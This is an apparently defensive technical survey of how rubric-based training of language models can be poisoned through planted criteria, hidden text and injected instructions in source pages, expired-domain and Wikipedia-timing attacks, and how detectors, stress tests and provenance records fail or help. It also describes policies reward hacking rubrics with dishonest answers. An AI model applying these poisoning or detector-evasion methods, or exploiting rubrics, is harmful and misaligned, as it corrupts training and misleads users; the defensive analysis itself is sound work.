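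The exposure formula allows a rough comparison of attackers if the judge's error rate is replaced by the share of training questions whose rubrics contain the planted criterion. Suppose the policy names brand X in 5% of its answers and the criterion is in 1% of the rubrics. With 256 answers per step, there would be about 0.13 rewarded answers per step, or 38 over 300 steps. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. A web author who influences a few rubrics could therefore fall well short of that range.

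If the maintainer of a shared collection added the criterion to every rubric, the same policy would produce 12.8 rewarded answers per step and could reach that range in about 20 to 60 steps. This comparison is crude because a planted criterion usually provides only part of the reward. A narrow habit, such as naming the brand only in answers about water filters, may also need fewer examples than a general one. Rando and Tramèr found something similar when they focused their attack on a single topic.

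Commercial training may be open to the same effects. Shan and Shao cite technical reports that describe using rubrics or similar criteria in training DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5, but note that companies often document these practices only partly.

None of these experiments tested a criterion that affects few of the questions and makes up little of the score. CHERRL applied its bonus to every question, and even the smallest bonus was 0.3. Researchers could adapt it by applying the bonus to 1% or 10% of the questions and reducing it to the weight of one criterion among 30. Most of the policies in these studies had fewer than 10 billion parameters, so training larger ones in the same way would show whether they learn to exploit such a weak bonus sooner.

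## Screening source text and testing rubrics before training

A developer can screen a page before the rubric writer reads it, inspect the criteria the rubric writer produces, and test the finished rubric on sample answers. Each check leaves gaps. For example, an injection detector misses false claims written in ordinary prose, and a fact check can approve a page that contains a hidden command if all its visible claims are true. The table lists seven checks in the order a pipeline would apply them.

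| Check | What it receives | What it decides | Known tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source selection | Search results | Which pages to open | None on rubric writing |
| Removal of hidden text | A page's code or a PDF | Which words a human reader would see | Deliberately hidden text, in small tests |
| Injection detection | The page's text | Whether it contains a command to a model | Deliberate attacks, some adapted to the defence |
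| Claim extraction | The page's text | Which statements to pass on | None on rubric writing |
| Corroboration | Claims and their sources | Whether independent sources agree | Ordinary errors |
| Inspection of criteria | One criterion at a time | Whether it is clear, relevant and necessary | Ordinary errors |
| Tests of the whole rubric | The rubric and sample answers | Whether better answers score higher | Answers that exploit the rubric, but no altered sources |

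The evidence is thin partly because the subject is new. Al Masoud and colleagues say that few studies focus on the security risks of using models as judges.

### Choosing sources and removing hidden text

A selection rule can favour pages with an accountable publisher and exclude pages that anyone can edit. That would have blocked the Reddit comments in the Cornell Tech study of research agents. It wouldn't stop a false claim on a normally reliable site or a hidden instruction in a research paper. The rule can also exclude sources the rubric writer needs. Forum posts, for example, may be the only record of how a product holds up after two years. The loss may be small for research questions, since *DEEPRUBRIC* matched DR Tulu using only Wikipedia and a collection of papers.

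The next check removes words that a human reader wouldn't see. A program can delete text that is tiny or the same colour as the background, or it can convert the page to an image and read the words from the image. In *Too Easily Fooled?*, none of the models detected the white text when they received screenshots instead of the PDFs. Both methods can also remove legitimate text, such as image descriptions for blind readers or answers that appear only after a click, and neither removes instructions that are visible on the page.

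A developer can also screen several versions of a page. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for injection detection on web pages, includes three text views of each page and measures how many attacks a model flags in at least one of them. Flagging a page when any view looks suspicious can only increase the number of attacks found, but it can also increase false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages in each of three views, and never the same page twice, it flags 3% of harmless pages overall.

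### Detecting instructions

A detector is usually a small model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection, and the developer chooses the score above which to block the text. The detection rate is the share of injections the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags.

Injections are so rare that even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a pipeline retrieves ten pages for each of 5,000 questions. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 500 of the 50,000 pages. At the frequency that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, fewer than one of the 50,000 would contain an injection on average. If an attacker had altered one page in a thousand, a detector with an 85% detection rate would find about 42 of the 50 altered pages, along with about 500 false alarms.

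Discarding a flagged page loses fairly little source text when nine others remain, but discarding every question with a flagged page would lose nearly 10% of the questions.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. It sets the threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for the measurement. This favours the detectors, because in practice a developer has to choose a threshold in advance. The evaluation includes three kinds of attack on an AI agent's tools and five others, since a detector can do well on familiar attacks and miss new ones.

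*PIDS-Bench* (2026) criticizes most evaluations for reporting a single score on examples that resemble the detector's training data. It tests seven detectors on disguised attacks, unfamiliar subjects, and harmless prompts that look like attacks. The harmless prompts matter for rubric writing because tutorials about prompt injection can also look like attacks, as they did in the Khodayari study. A detector that blocks those tutorials removes some of the best sources for questions on computer security, so its mistakes are mainly in that subject.

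*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that its tool detected 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of attacks on three outside benchmarks, which together contain 8,276 attack prompts. Pattern-based detection found 95% to 100% of attempts to steal data or openly override instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections that lacked the usual keywords. A request in a rubric to favour a product could easily be that subtle. The tool's improved detection also raised the false-positive rate by 2.95 percentage points on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts with attack-like wording. The paper leaves a full test against adaptive attackers, who adjust their text to get past a particular defence, for a later version.

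*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight defences, including three detectors, and found that none both resisted adaptive attacks and remained useful on harmless input. These results may overstate the risk from a web author, who usually can't see whether a rubric writer obeyed an instruction. But a web author can practise on a public detector, so its published detection rate may not hold against a determined attacker.

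### Separating claims from the page

A pipeline can have a separate model extract the factual claims from a source page. For each claim, the extractor fills in a fixed form with the statement, the supporting passage and the page's address. The rubric writer then receives the statements as data, without the rest of the page.

This reduces the chance that an injection reaches the rubric writer, but the extractor still reads the page and may follow the injected instructions. Small models are risky extractors because the smallest ones in the Khodayari study followed injected instructions most often. A fixed form limits what a compromised extractor can pass on, but an attacker could still pass instructions through the statement field, which holds ordinary prose.

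Extraction doesn't protect against slanted content. A false claim such as "Boiling water removes lead" is well formed, so it passes. Extraction can also turn accurate statements into false ones by dropping qualifications. For example, a page might say that a filter removes lead only until its cartridge wears out, and the extractor might keep only the claim that the filter removes lead.

### Corroborating claims

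Corroboration tests a claim against other sources, which need to be independent. Ten sites that copy one press release provide no more evidence than the press release itself, so a program has to look for shared wording, ownership and citations as well as count web addresses. It can still miss a network that rewrites the same claim in different words, or an honest mistake that many writers took from one textbook.

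The factuality analysis in DR Tulu is a form of corroboration, but it didn't penalise unconfirmed claims. Screening that leaves unconfirmed claims unpenalised would work poorly, since a false claim about an obscure product may be impossible to refute from other pages.

Rejecting every unconfirmed claim would exclude many new research findings, which often have only one source. It would also exclude many specific facts, which are much of what web search adds to a rubric. A less strict rule would keep an unconfirmed claim out of the required criteria until a person has checked it. An answer could still mention the claim, but wouldn't lose points for leaving it out.

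Sources can also disagree. *ImpossibleRubrics*, the stress test of automatically generated rubrics, includes tasks in which credible sources contradict each other on the facts. On 16% to 24% of these tasks, rubrics from three Claude models scored a dishonest answer at least as high as the honest one. Even when screening finds the disagreement, the rubric still has to reward an answer for acknowledging it.

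### Inspecting each criterion

Existing pipelines inspect their criteria mostly for form and usefulness. Bhattarai and colleagues' structural checks would pass the criterion "tells the reader to boil the water" if its fields were complete and its weight valid.

Goel and colleagues use a selector model to screen content. It judges criteria by quality and diversity, scores the research goal and rubric against set standards, and grades a reference solution under the rubric. It then chooses the example with the highest average score. But a single model writes the goal, rubric and reference solution from one paper, so a false claim in the paper may appear in both the rubric and the solution, and their agreement would raise the score. The project's expert review did not test whether reviewers could spot deliberately altered criteria.

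A more suspicious reviewer would ask whether a good answer could leave the point out and whether the criterion names a product that the source's owner profits from. These questions would catch "recommends brand X", but they would also flag a fair criterion when the prompt asks the policy to compare particular brands. A language model's general approval isn't a substitute for these questions, since the reviewing model in the experiment by Ding and colleagues preferred the altered rubric every time.

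A structural check could also limit how much one criterion counts. Bhattarai and colleagues break down the difference between two answers' scores as follows:

$$S(a)-S(b)=\sum_k \alpha_k\,[z_k(a)-z_k(b)]$$

Here α_k is criterion k's share of the total weight, and z_k is the verdict on that criterion, from 0 to 1. A criterion with 5% of the weight can change the difference between two scores by at most 0.05. The listed checks include a minimum total weight but no maximum weight for a single criterion. A maximum would limit the damage when answers differ on several criteria. It would help less when answers tie on every other criterion, because group-relative training magnifies small differences in score.

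### Filtering a whole training set

Some manipulation is visible only across many examples. A recommendation for brand X may look reasonable in one rubric about water filters but suspicious in 300 rubrics on different subjects. A data filter can search the whole set for unusual words, repeated sources or features that correlate with unexpectedly high scores. This search will miss a claim planted in a single rubric, and it may flag honest repetition, such as advice to see a doctor in medical rubrics.

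False alarms can make such a filter useless. One trigger detector in *BADJUDGE* flagged most clean answers along with the poisoned ones. At those rates, a filter applied to 100,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, would remove 940 poisoned examples and nearly 82,000 clean ones.

The detection rate alone also doesn't show whether a filter is good enough, because the number of poisoned documents left matters more than the percentage removed. Removing half of 500 poisoned documents would leave 250, enough for the pretraining attack by Souly and colleagues to work, while removing 90% would leave 50, which is too few. The number needed to change a judge or a rubric-trained policy is unknown.

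### Stress tests with impossible questions

*ImpossibleRubrics* tests whether a rubric rewards an honest answer when the evidence doesn't settle the question. It has 169 tasks, each with a small set of documents and a question that calls for a conclusion the documents can't support. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents. Another model writes an answer to score as highly as possible under that rubric, and a judge compares it with a prepared honest answer. The rubric fails if the dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one.

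One task asked for an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents gave no such number and reported that there were no prevention trials. The generated rubric treated the absence of trials as a probability of zero and gave full credit on one criterion for the answer "0.0%". That answer scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Failures were most common when the evidence was insufficient, at 52% to 60% for the three Claude models. There were none when the documents directly contradicted the question's premise. On 45 hard tasks, failure rates ranged from 36% to 98% across the eleven rubric writers. A generic rubric that rewarded confident, well-cited answers failed on 64% of these tasks, and the rubrics from seven of the eleven writers did no better. The paper suggests that specific criteria can show an attacker what to claim.

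Rubrics based on a list of permitted and prohibited claims for each task failed on none of the 45. This shows that better rubrics are possible, but the final check for dishonesty used the same lists, so the result is partly built into the test. Adding a general instruction to reward faithful use of the evidence helped less. It reduced the failure rate from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the reduction for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically clear, and that was before any correction for testing three models.

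Results also varied between rubrics from the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each hard task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks some failed while others passed. Developers should therefore test the exact rubric they will use in training rather than rely on results from another version.

The rubrics did better when nobody was trying to exploit them. In a study of 18 hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each question without seeing the rubric. The answer with the highest rubric score was dishonest on 27.8% of tasks, compared with 44.4% for an answer chosen at random. The highest-scoring answer was always honest when at least one of the five was, which was the case on 13 tasks. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but the study did not train a policy, which could learn to produce answers that exploit the rubric.

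The benchmark also checks for excessive caution. On 48 questions with clear answers, the correct answer ranked first under every generated rubric tested. The generic rubric also made no errors on a smaller set of these checks, so passing them rules out only very poor rubrics.

None of this tests resistance to altered sources. Every document in a task counts as valid evidence, so a rubric that repeated a planted claim would pass. A developer could adapt the benchmark by adding a document containing a false claim to each task and checking whether the claim becomes a rubric criterion.

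### Repairing a rubric with bad answers

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, also repair the flaws that such answers expose. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but does the task badly. A quality judge without access to the rubric must confirm that the answer has a serious fault. A repair model then revises the rubric. The method accepts the revision only if the bad answer loses points and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops after three rounds without an accepted change.

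The researchers measured how often the rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the question | 70.11% |
| Attacker describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.69% |
| Attacker writes an answer without trying to include a fault | 72.80% |
| Best competing method | 73.97% |
| Full RubricArmor process | 77.09% |

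The second row shows that acting on unconfirmed suspicions can make rubrics less accurate. On one difficult set of chat questions, repairs based on faults that were described but not confirmed reduced accuracy from 74.67% to 69.08%, probably because the new criteria penalised valid answers. The full process improved the rubrics without making them much longer. On one group of tests, the average rubric grew from 4.36 criteria to 4.66.

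The benefit for trained models was smaller. The researchers used rubrics for 2,000 questions to train three policies and compared them on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons, by 0.1 to 1.6 points.

These rubrics came from the questions alone, so the experiments didn't involve source pages. The method might still catch some planted facts. For example, an answer that recommends boiling water to remove lead would satisfy the false criterion and harm the user. A quality judge that could recognize the claim as false could confirm the fault, but one that accepted it as true would approve the answer. By default, the same model serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, which makes a shared mistake more likely.

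### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout happens during training and does not change the rubric's text. At each step, a program ignores a random part of the rubric and uses the same remaining criteria for every answer in a group. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026) designed it to make reward hacking harder, since a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns credit at every step.

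They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to separate test questions. The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
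|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mainly slowed the later decline. Even with half the criteria dropped, the ResearchQA score fell 12 points from its best value. A developer with the budget for regular checks by a stronger judge might get much of the same benefit by stopping training earlier. In the medical test, dropping 60% of the criteria was too much, and the late score was slightly lower than without dropout.

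The researchers also tested giving more weight to criteria on which the answers differ most. This method scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, below training with neither method. DR Tulu's pruning rule similarly favors criteria that separate answers, so the result is a reason to test that rule carefully, although each score comes from a single run.

Before the division by the standard deviation, random dropout reduces every criterion's average effect by the same proportion, including a planted criterion's. In the water-filter example, answers recommending brand X and answers advising a water test both had an average advantage of +0.71. If training dropped one of the four criteria at random each time, both averages would fall to about +0.60. The policy would still learn to recommend the brand as strongly as it learned to recommend the test.

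Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues therefore tested block dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. Block dropout scored better than dropping criteria separately at every model size.

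### Removing one criterion at a time

Removing criteria one at a time can show which ones decide the ranking. The developer scores a set of sample answers, then recalculates the scores with each criterion left out in turn. This takes only arithmetic if the judge has already given a separate verdict on each criterion, but a judge that gives one overall rating would have to grade the answers again each time.

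The table applies this audit to the four answers about water filters. Each score is the number of criteria the answer meets, and the numbers of supporting pages are invented.

| Criterion removed | A | B | C | D | Change in ranking | Independent pages that support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | – | – |
| Suggests a filter certified for lead | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | None | 6 |
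| Explains when to change the cartridge | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | None | 4 |
| Advises testing the water first | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | B draws level with C, and A falls level with D | 3 |
| Recommends brand X | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | A draws level with C, and B falls level with D | 1 |

Two criteria affect the ranking, and one of them is good advice, so influence alone can't identify manipulation. The developer sends a criterion to a human reviewer only if it changes the ranking and rests on a single independent source. Here, only the brand recommendation meets both conditions. The reviewer needs to see the original passage, so the pipeline has to record where each criterion came from.

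The audit can miss manipulation in several ways. If three criteria all recommended brand X in different words, the scores would be 3, 5, 6 and 2, and removing any one of the three would leave the ranking unchanged. Removing similar criteria together, as block dropout does, would solve this. If none of the sample answers names the brand, removing a criterion that recommends it changes nothing, even though that criterion could matter later in training. To catch such criteria, the developer can add sample answers that repeat claims from the source pages, and run the audit again as the policy changes. But no removal test can reveal a criterion that a slanted page kept out of the rubric.

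The ranking can also stay the same while the training signal changes, because group-relative training depends on how far apart the scores are. Comparing each answer's advantage before and after the removal would make the audit more sensitive, but it would also flag more criteria.

Human review could become the main expense. Suppose 5,000 rubrics contain 40,000 criteria, a quarter affect the ranking, and a fifth of those have only one source. Reviewers would have to check 2,000 criteria, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each. Most of these criteria would probably have been written in good faith, since specialised facts often have a single source, and two minutes may be too little to verify them. No known test has measured how well the audit catches deliberately planted criteria. A developer could measure this by adding false criteria to some of the rubrics, then counting how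 many reach the reviewers and how many they reject.

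## Recording and verifying where grading text came from

A developer can check a suspicious criterion quickly if the pipeline kept a copy of the page behind it. Otherwise, the developer must rely on the live page, which its owner may have changed or deleted. *PROV-DM*, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing something. For a criterion, the entities include web pages and prompts, and the activities include retrieving a page and rewriting it.

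### A record for one criterion

This invented record belongs to the false criterion from the question about water filters and lead pipes.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | "Tells the reader to boil the water", weight 4 |
| Source address | tapwater-advice.example/lead |
| Retrieved | 3 March 2026, 09:14 UTC |
| Stored copy | File P-88: the page as received, and the text extracted from it |
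| SHA-256 hash of each version | 7c1e…b40a and 19fd…e273 |
| Passage used | Third paragraph |
| Rubric writer | Model W, January 2026 version, with prompt version 12 |
| Later edits | 5 March: a script raised the weight from 3 to 4 |
| Approved by | Reviewer 6, on 6 March |
| Training runs | 31 and 34 |

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash that turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. A matching code therefore shows that the stored copy hasn't changed since the program calculated the hash. A mismatch doesn't show what changed, so the developer needs the copy as well. Many pages contain dates or advertisements that differ on every visit, which is a reason to hash the extracted text separately.

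The prompt version matters because the rubric writer's instructions, rather than the page, may have caused a bad criterion. The list of edits can show that a criterion was harmless until someone changed it.

A rubric writer often reads several pages at once and may credit a criterion to the wrong one. The pipeline should therefore keep every page it supplied, including pages that led to no criterion. If a slanted page kept the advice to test the water out of the rubric, there would be no criterion whose source could be recorded, but the list of pages would still show what the rubric writer had read.

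Some pipelines already keep part of this information. *DEEPRUBRIC* links each factual criterion to its supporting documents, and Bhattarai and colleagues store a hash of each source document. Copies of the source pages need little space. At 100 kilobytes a page, ten pages for each of 5,000 questions would take up 5 gigabytes.

### From a manipulated page to the affected runs

Suppose that in April the developer learns that someone has put false advice on the page about lead. The developer first checks the stored copy. If the false advice isn't there, it was added after 3 March, and the rubrics made from that copy are unaffected. In this example, the copy does contain the false advice.

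The developer then searches the records for the page's address and for the same passage on other sites, and finds 14 false criteria in the rubrics for 11 questions. Two training runs, each with 32 questions per step, used those rubrics, and their logs record the judge's verdict on every criterion.

| | Run 31 | Run 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 400 | 250 |
| Groups of answers to the 11 questions | 28 | 18 |
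| Groups whose answers got different verdicts on a false criterion | 17 | 0 |
| First such group | Step 38 | – |
| Later models that depend on the run | Run 40 and one judge | None |

Run 34 needs no repair, provided the rubric score was the whole reward. Within each of its groups, every answer got the same verdict on the false criteria, so those criteria had no effect on the advantages. In run 31, the false criteria affected 17 updates. Run 40 started from a checkpoint of run 31, and the judge was trained on run 31's answers, so both may have inherited the effect.

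Without the last field of the record, the developer would have to search the training data of every run. That search would identify the exposed runs, but it wouldn't show whether the exposure affected the model. The 17 exposed groups out of 12,800 in run 31 may have had no noticeable effect, and the developer would have to question the model about lead in water to find out.

### Pages that change after a dataset lists them

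Many datasets contain web addresses instead of copies of the content, because of storage costs, privacy or copyright. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how this lets outsiders change a dataset after its publication. They studied image datasets published as lists of addresses with captions. Users had to download the images from the original sites, where the content might have changed since the list was made. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

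The easiest way to gain control of an old address is to buy its domain name after the owner lets it expire. For some of the datasets, the table shows the share of images on expired domains and the minimum share that $1,000 could have bought.

| Dataset | Released | Images, in millions | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
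| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |

The last column of the paper's table ranges from 0.01% to 0.61% across all the datasets, while the paper's text gives 0.02% to 0.79%. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

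To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They answered each request with an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the method and found none.

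The buyer of a domain controls the image but not the caption, much as a web author controls a page but not the question in a rubric dataset. In a local simulation with LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) without changing their captions made the trained model misclassify a chosen image in 60% of attempts.

The same could happen to a rubric dataset that lists source addresses and has users regenerate the criteria from them. A dataset of finished criteria avoids this, but its users can't check the sources unless they can also get copies of them. Nobody appears to have measured how many of the source pages for existing rubrics are on expired domains.

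### Edits timed to a snapshot

Editors usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia within minutes, but a stored copy made before the removal keeps it permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term frontrunning for timing an edit so that it is copied before editors remove it. Wikipedia published its copies on a regular schedule, and the researchers could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. About a third of the removals they studied took more than an hour.

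From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The estimates assume that Wikipedia does nothing to stop a flood of bad edits, and the researchers expected blocks and edit limits to keep a real attacker well below them. A person who wants to change a few chosen articles is a more realistic threat, and could try several times.

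"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposes that Wikipedia copy articles in random order, or hold each snapshot back while trusted moderators correct it. It estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits removed from 50% to 90%. A rubric pipeline could similarly compare each page with an older archived version and hold back any passage that is only a few days old, though this would also delay genuine news.

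### The hash check and what has changed since

Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers guard against split-view poisoning by publishing a SHA-256 hash with every address. The download program hashes what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. Six of the datasets the researchers studied now come with these hashes. They also added the check as an option to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. But three large datasets released after the paper's first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

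The check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Sites had resized or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have rejected 62% of the images still online. Web pages probably change even more often than images, so a developer who wants to reuse a page should store a copy and use the hash to verify it.

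The prices date from 2023 and don't show what an attacker would pay today. The emphasis on percentages is also dated. Carlini and colleagues compared the shares they could buy with the 0.01% that earlier attacks had needed, but Souly and colleagues later found that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share. If so, even 0.01% of a very large dataset is far more than some attacks need.

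### What each standard attests

Several standards could hold parts of the record for a criterion. They differ in what they describe and in whose claims the reader has to trust.

| Scheme | What it describes | What a valid record establishes | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croissant 1.1 | A dataset, its files or single values | The stated sources and processing steps, and the hash of each file if the publisher gives one | The dataset's publisher |
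| Data Provenance Standards | A dataset | The stated origin, movement and quality of the data | The data's supplier |
| C2PA Content Credentials | A single file, such as a recording or document | The record belongs to the file and is free from tampering | The signer of the credential |
| Signed dataset or model | An exact set of files | The holder of a particular key approved these files | The signer |

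Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing machine learning datasets, developed by MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. Version 1.1 came out in January 2026. The *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026) lets users record provenance for a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value, so a rubric collection could list the source page and writer of each criterion. MLCommons strongly recommends file hashes for datasets with version numbers, but advises against them for files that are still changing. A rubric that grows during training would therefore need a saved version after each change.

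A dataset can have Croissant metadata without having a useful provenance record. MLCommons (2026) reports that 700,000 datasets carry the metadata and that Common Crawl has adopted version 1.1. But the required fields include details like the name, licence and creator, and none covers how the publisher derived the data. Publishers can also fill in a field wrongly. Even the specification's opening example labels 32-character codes as SHA-256 hashes, which should have 64 characters.

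Documenting datasets by hand is another obstacle. *CroissantMiner* (2026), a test of software that extracts this metadata from papers, describes dataset documentation as fragmented and inconsistent. It cites a survey in which 16% of authors at a major conference's dataset track had trouble with their submission, mainly with hosting limits and generating Croissant metadata. People created more than 32,000 datasets a month on the sharing site Hugging Face in 2025, too many to document manually. A rubric pipeline can avoid much of this work by saving the address, time and prompt version automatically as it runs.

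The Data Provenance Standards come from businesses that buy and exchange data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 organisations, including IBM, Mastercard and Pfizer, wrote the first version, published in July 2024. The standards body OASIS then took them over. OASIS's *Invitation to comment* (2026) presents a draft dated 7 May 2026, open for public review until 12 June. The draft is meant to let software check the origin, quality and intended use of data. A provenance record of this kind would suit a company that buys a rubric collection, though it wouldn't replace the link from each criterion to the passage behind it.

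The Content Credential from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is a record cryptographically tied to an individual file. Version 2.3 of the specification, *Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026), covers PDFs among other formats, so a research paper could carry a signed history. If someone altered the file without updating the record, validation should fail. A later signer can attach a new credential to a file with gaps in its history, and readers then have to trust that signer (C2PA, 2025).

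A digital signature can also cover an entire rubric collection or a trained model. The publisher signs the files' hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This check would expose a modified copy of a collection such as RubricHub. Someone who had taken over the maintainer's account would also be unable to sign altered files, unless the signing key was stored there too. A signature doesn't protect against a maintainer who raises the weight of every criterion about brevity and then signs the result.

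### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the US cybersecurity agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends a signed provenance database in which users can add entries but not change old ones. It also recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a revision sign it. The data to be signed includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which clearly covers preference votes. The guidance doesn't mention rubrics, but they would fit under its wider category of post-training processes that affect a model's parameters.

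The guidance also says developers should check the database's certificate before each training run, and abort the run and audit the data if the check fails. For lists of web addresses, it adopts the hash check that Carlini and colleagues proposed and adds regular checks by the maintainer. Hashes help less with freshly crawled pages, according to the guidance, because no trusted original exists to compare them with. For those pages, it suggests accepting a claim only if many sites agree. It advises organisations that can't examine the data properly to avoid web-crawled datasets for now.

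It repeats the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia without the researchers' warning that a real attacker would probably achieve less. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are only a few, but the results from Souly and colleagues make that a weak defence.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a taxonomy that gives developers a common vocabulary for such attacks and the defences against them. Vassilev said in a presentation on the subject that about 0.001% of the data can be enough to cause failures. Neither the taxonomy nor the NSA's guidance is law.

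### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024) legally requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants, but a general chatbot doesn't automatically count as one. These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

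Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models, including large language models, to publish a summary of the content used for training. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027. Providers must also keep technical documentation covering the type and provenance of the training data, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request.

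The public summary wouldn't help anyone trace a planted criterion. According to the Act's introductory text, it should give a broad overview instead of technical detail, particularly to help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. It is also unclear whether a page counts as training content if only the rubric writer has read it.

### Origin is not truth

The advice in the boiling-water criterion would still be false even if its record were perfect, with the right address, a matching hash, a real reviewer and a page the site had signed with a valid credential. This limit is part of C2PA's design. C2PA's *Content Credentials* includes the principle that the specification should not judge whether provenance data is good or bad, only whether it is well formed, belongs to the file and is free from tampering. The NSA likewise warns in its guidance that credentials alone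 don't show whether content is true.

A rubric can be unfair even when its source is honest and signed. If an industry group published its position on lead pipes, for example, a rubric based on that page alone would favour one side. Rejecting unsigned pages could make this worse, since companies and large publishers are more likely than forum users to sign what they publish.

Provenance records can still help a reviewer judge content, for example by showing whether the pages that support a claim are independent of each other. They may also show that all the false criteria came through a single prompt version or reviewer, in which case the source page may not be the main problem.

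### Why replacing a rubric leaves the model unchanged

Deleting the boiling-water criterion changes the reward for future answers, but the policy's parameters still reflect the 17 affected updates from run 31.

Further training with the corrected rubric may not remove the habit either. An answer that meets the three honest criteria scores 1 whether or not it also recommends boiling, so the corrected reward neither encourages nor discourages the bad advice. If training penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference copy, and that copy predates the false criterion, the penalty may slowly pull the policy back.

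Adding a criterion with a negative weight for the false advice would discourage it, but would have little effect if the policy gave the advice in nearly every answer, because few groups would then contain answers without it. Supervised training on corrected answers avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the policy writes. But it may hide the habit without removing it, since reasoning about reward returned in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

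The more reliable repair is to go back to a checkpoint from before the first affected update and repeat the training with corrected rubrics. If run 31 saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, the last clean one is at step 25, so the developer has to repeat 375 of the 400 steps. This is typical, because training mixes its questions at random. When k affected groups are spread over N steps, the first one comes on average after about

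$$\frac{N}{k+1}$$

steps, which is about step 22 for 17 groups in 400 steps. Rolling back therefore saves little unless the false criteria entered late, as they could in a pipeline that adds criteria during training.

Replacing run 31 doesn't change run 40 or the judge, so both also need repair. If run 40 started from a checkpoint after step 38, the developer has to train it again from the repaired model. The judge needs new training examples, and the developer has to check any scores it has already given to other models. The developer can replace a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.
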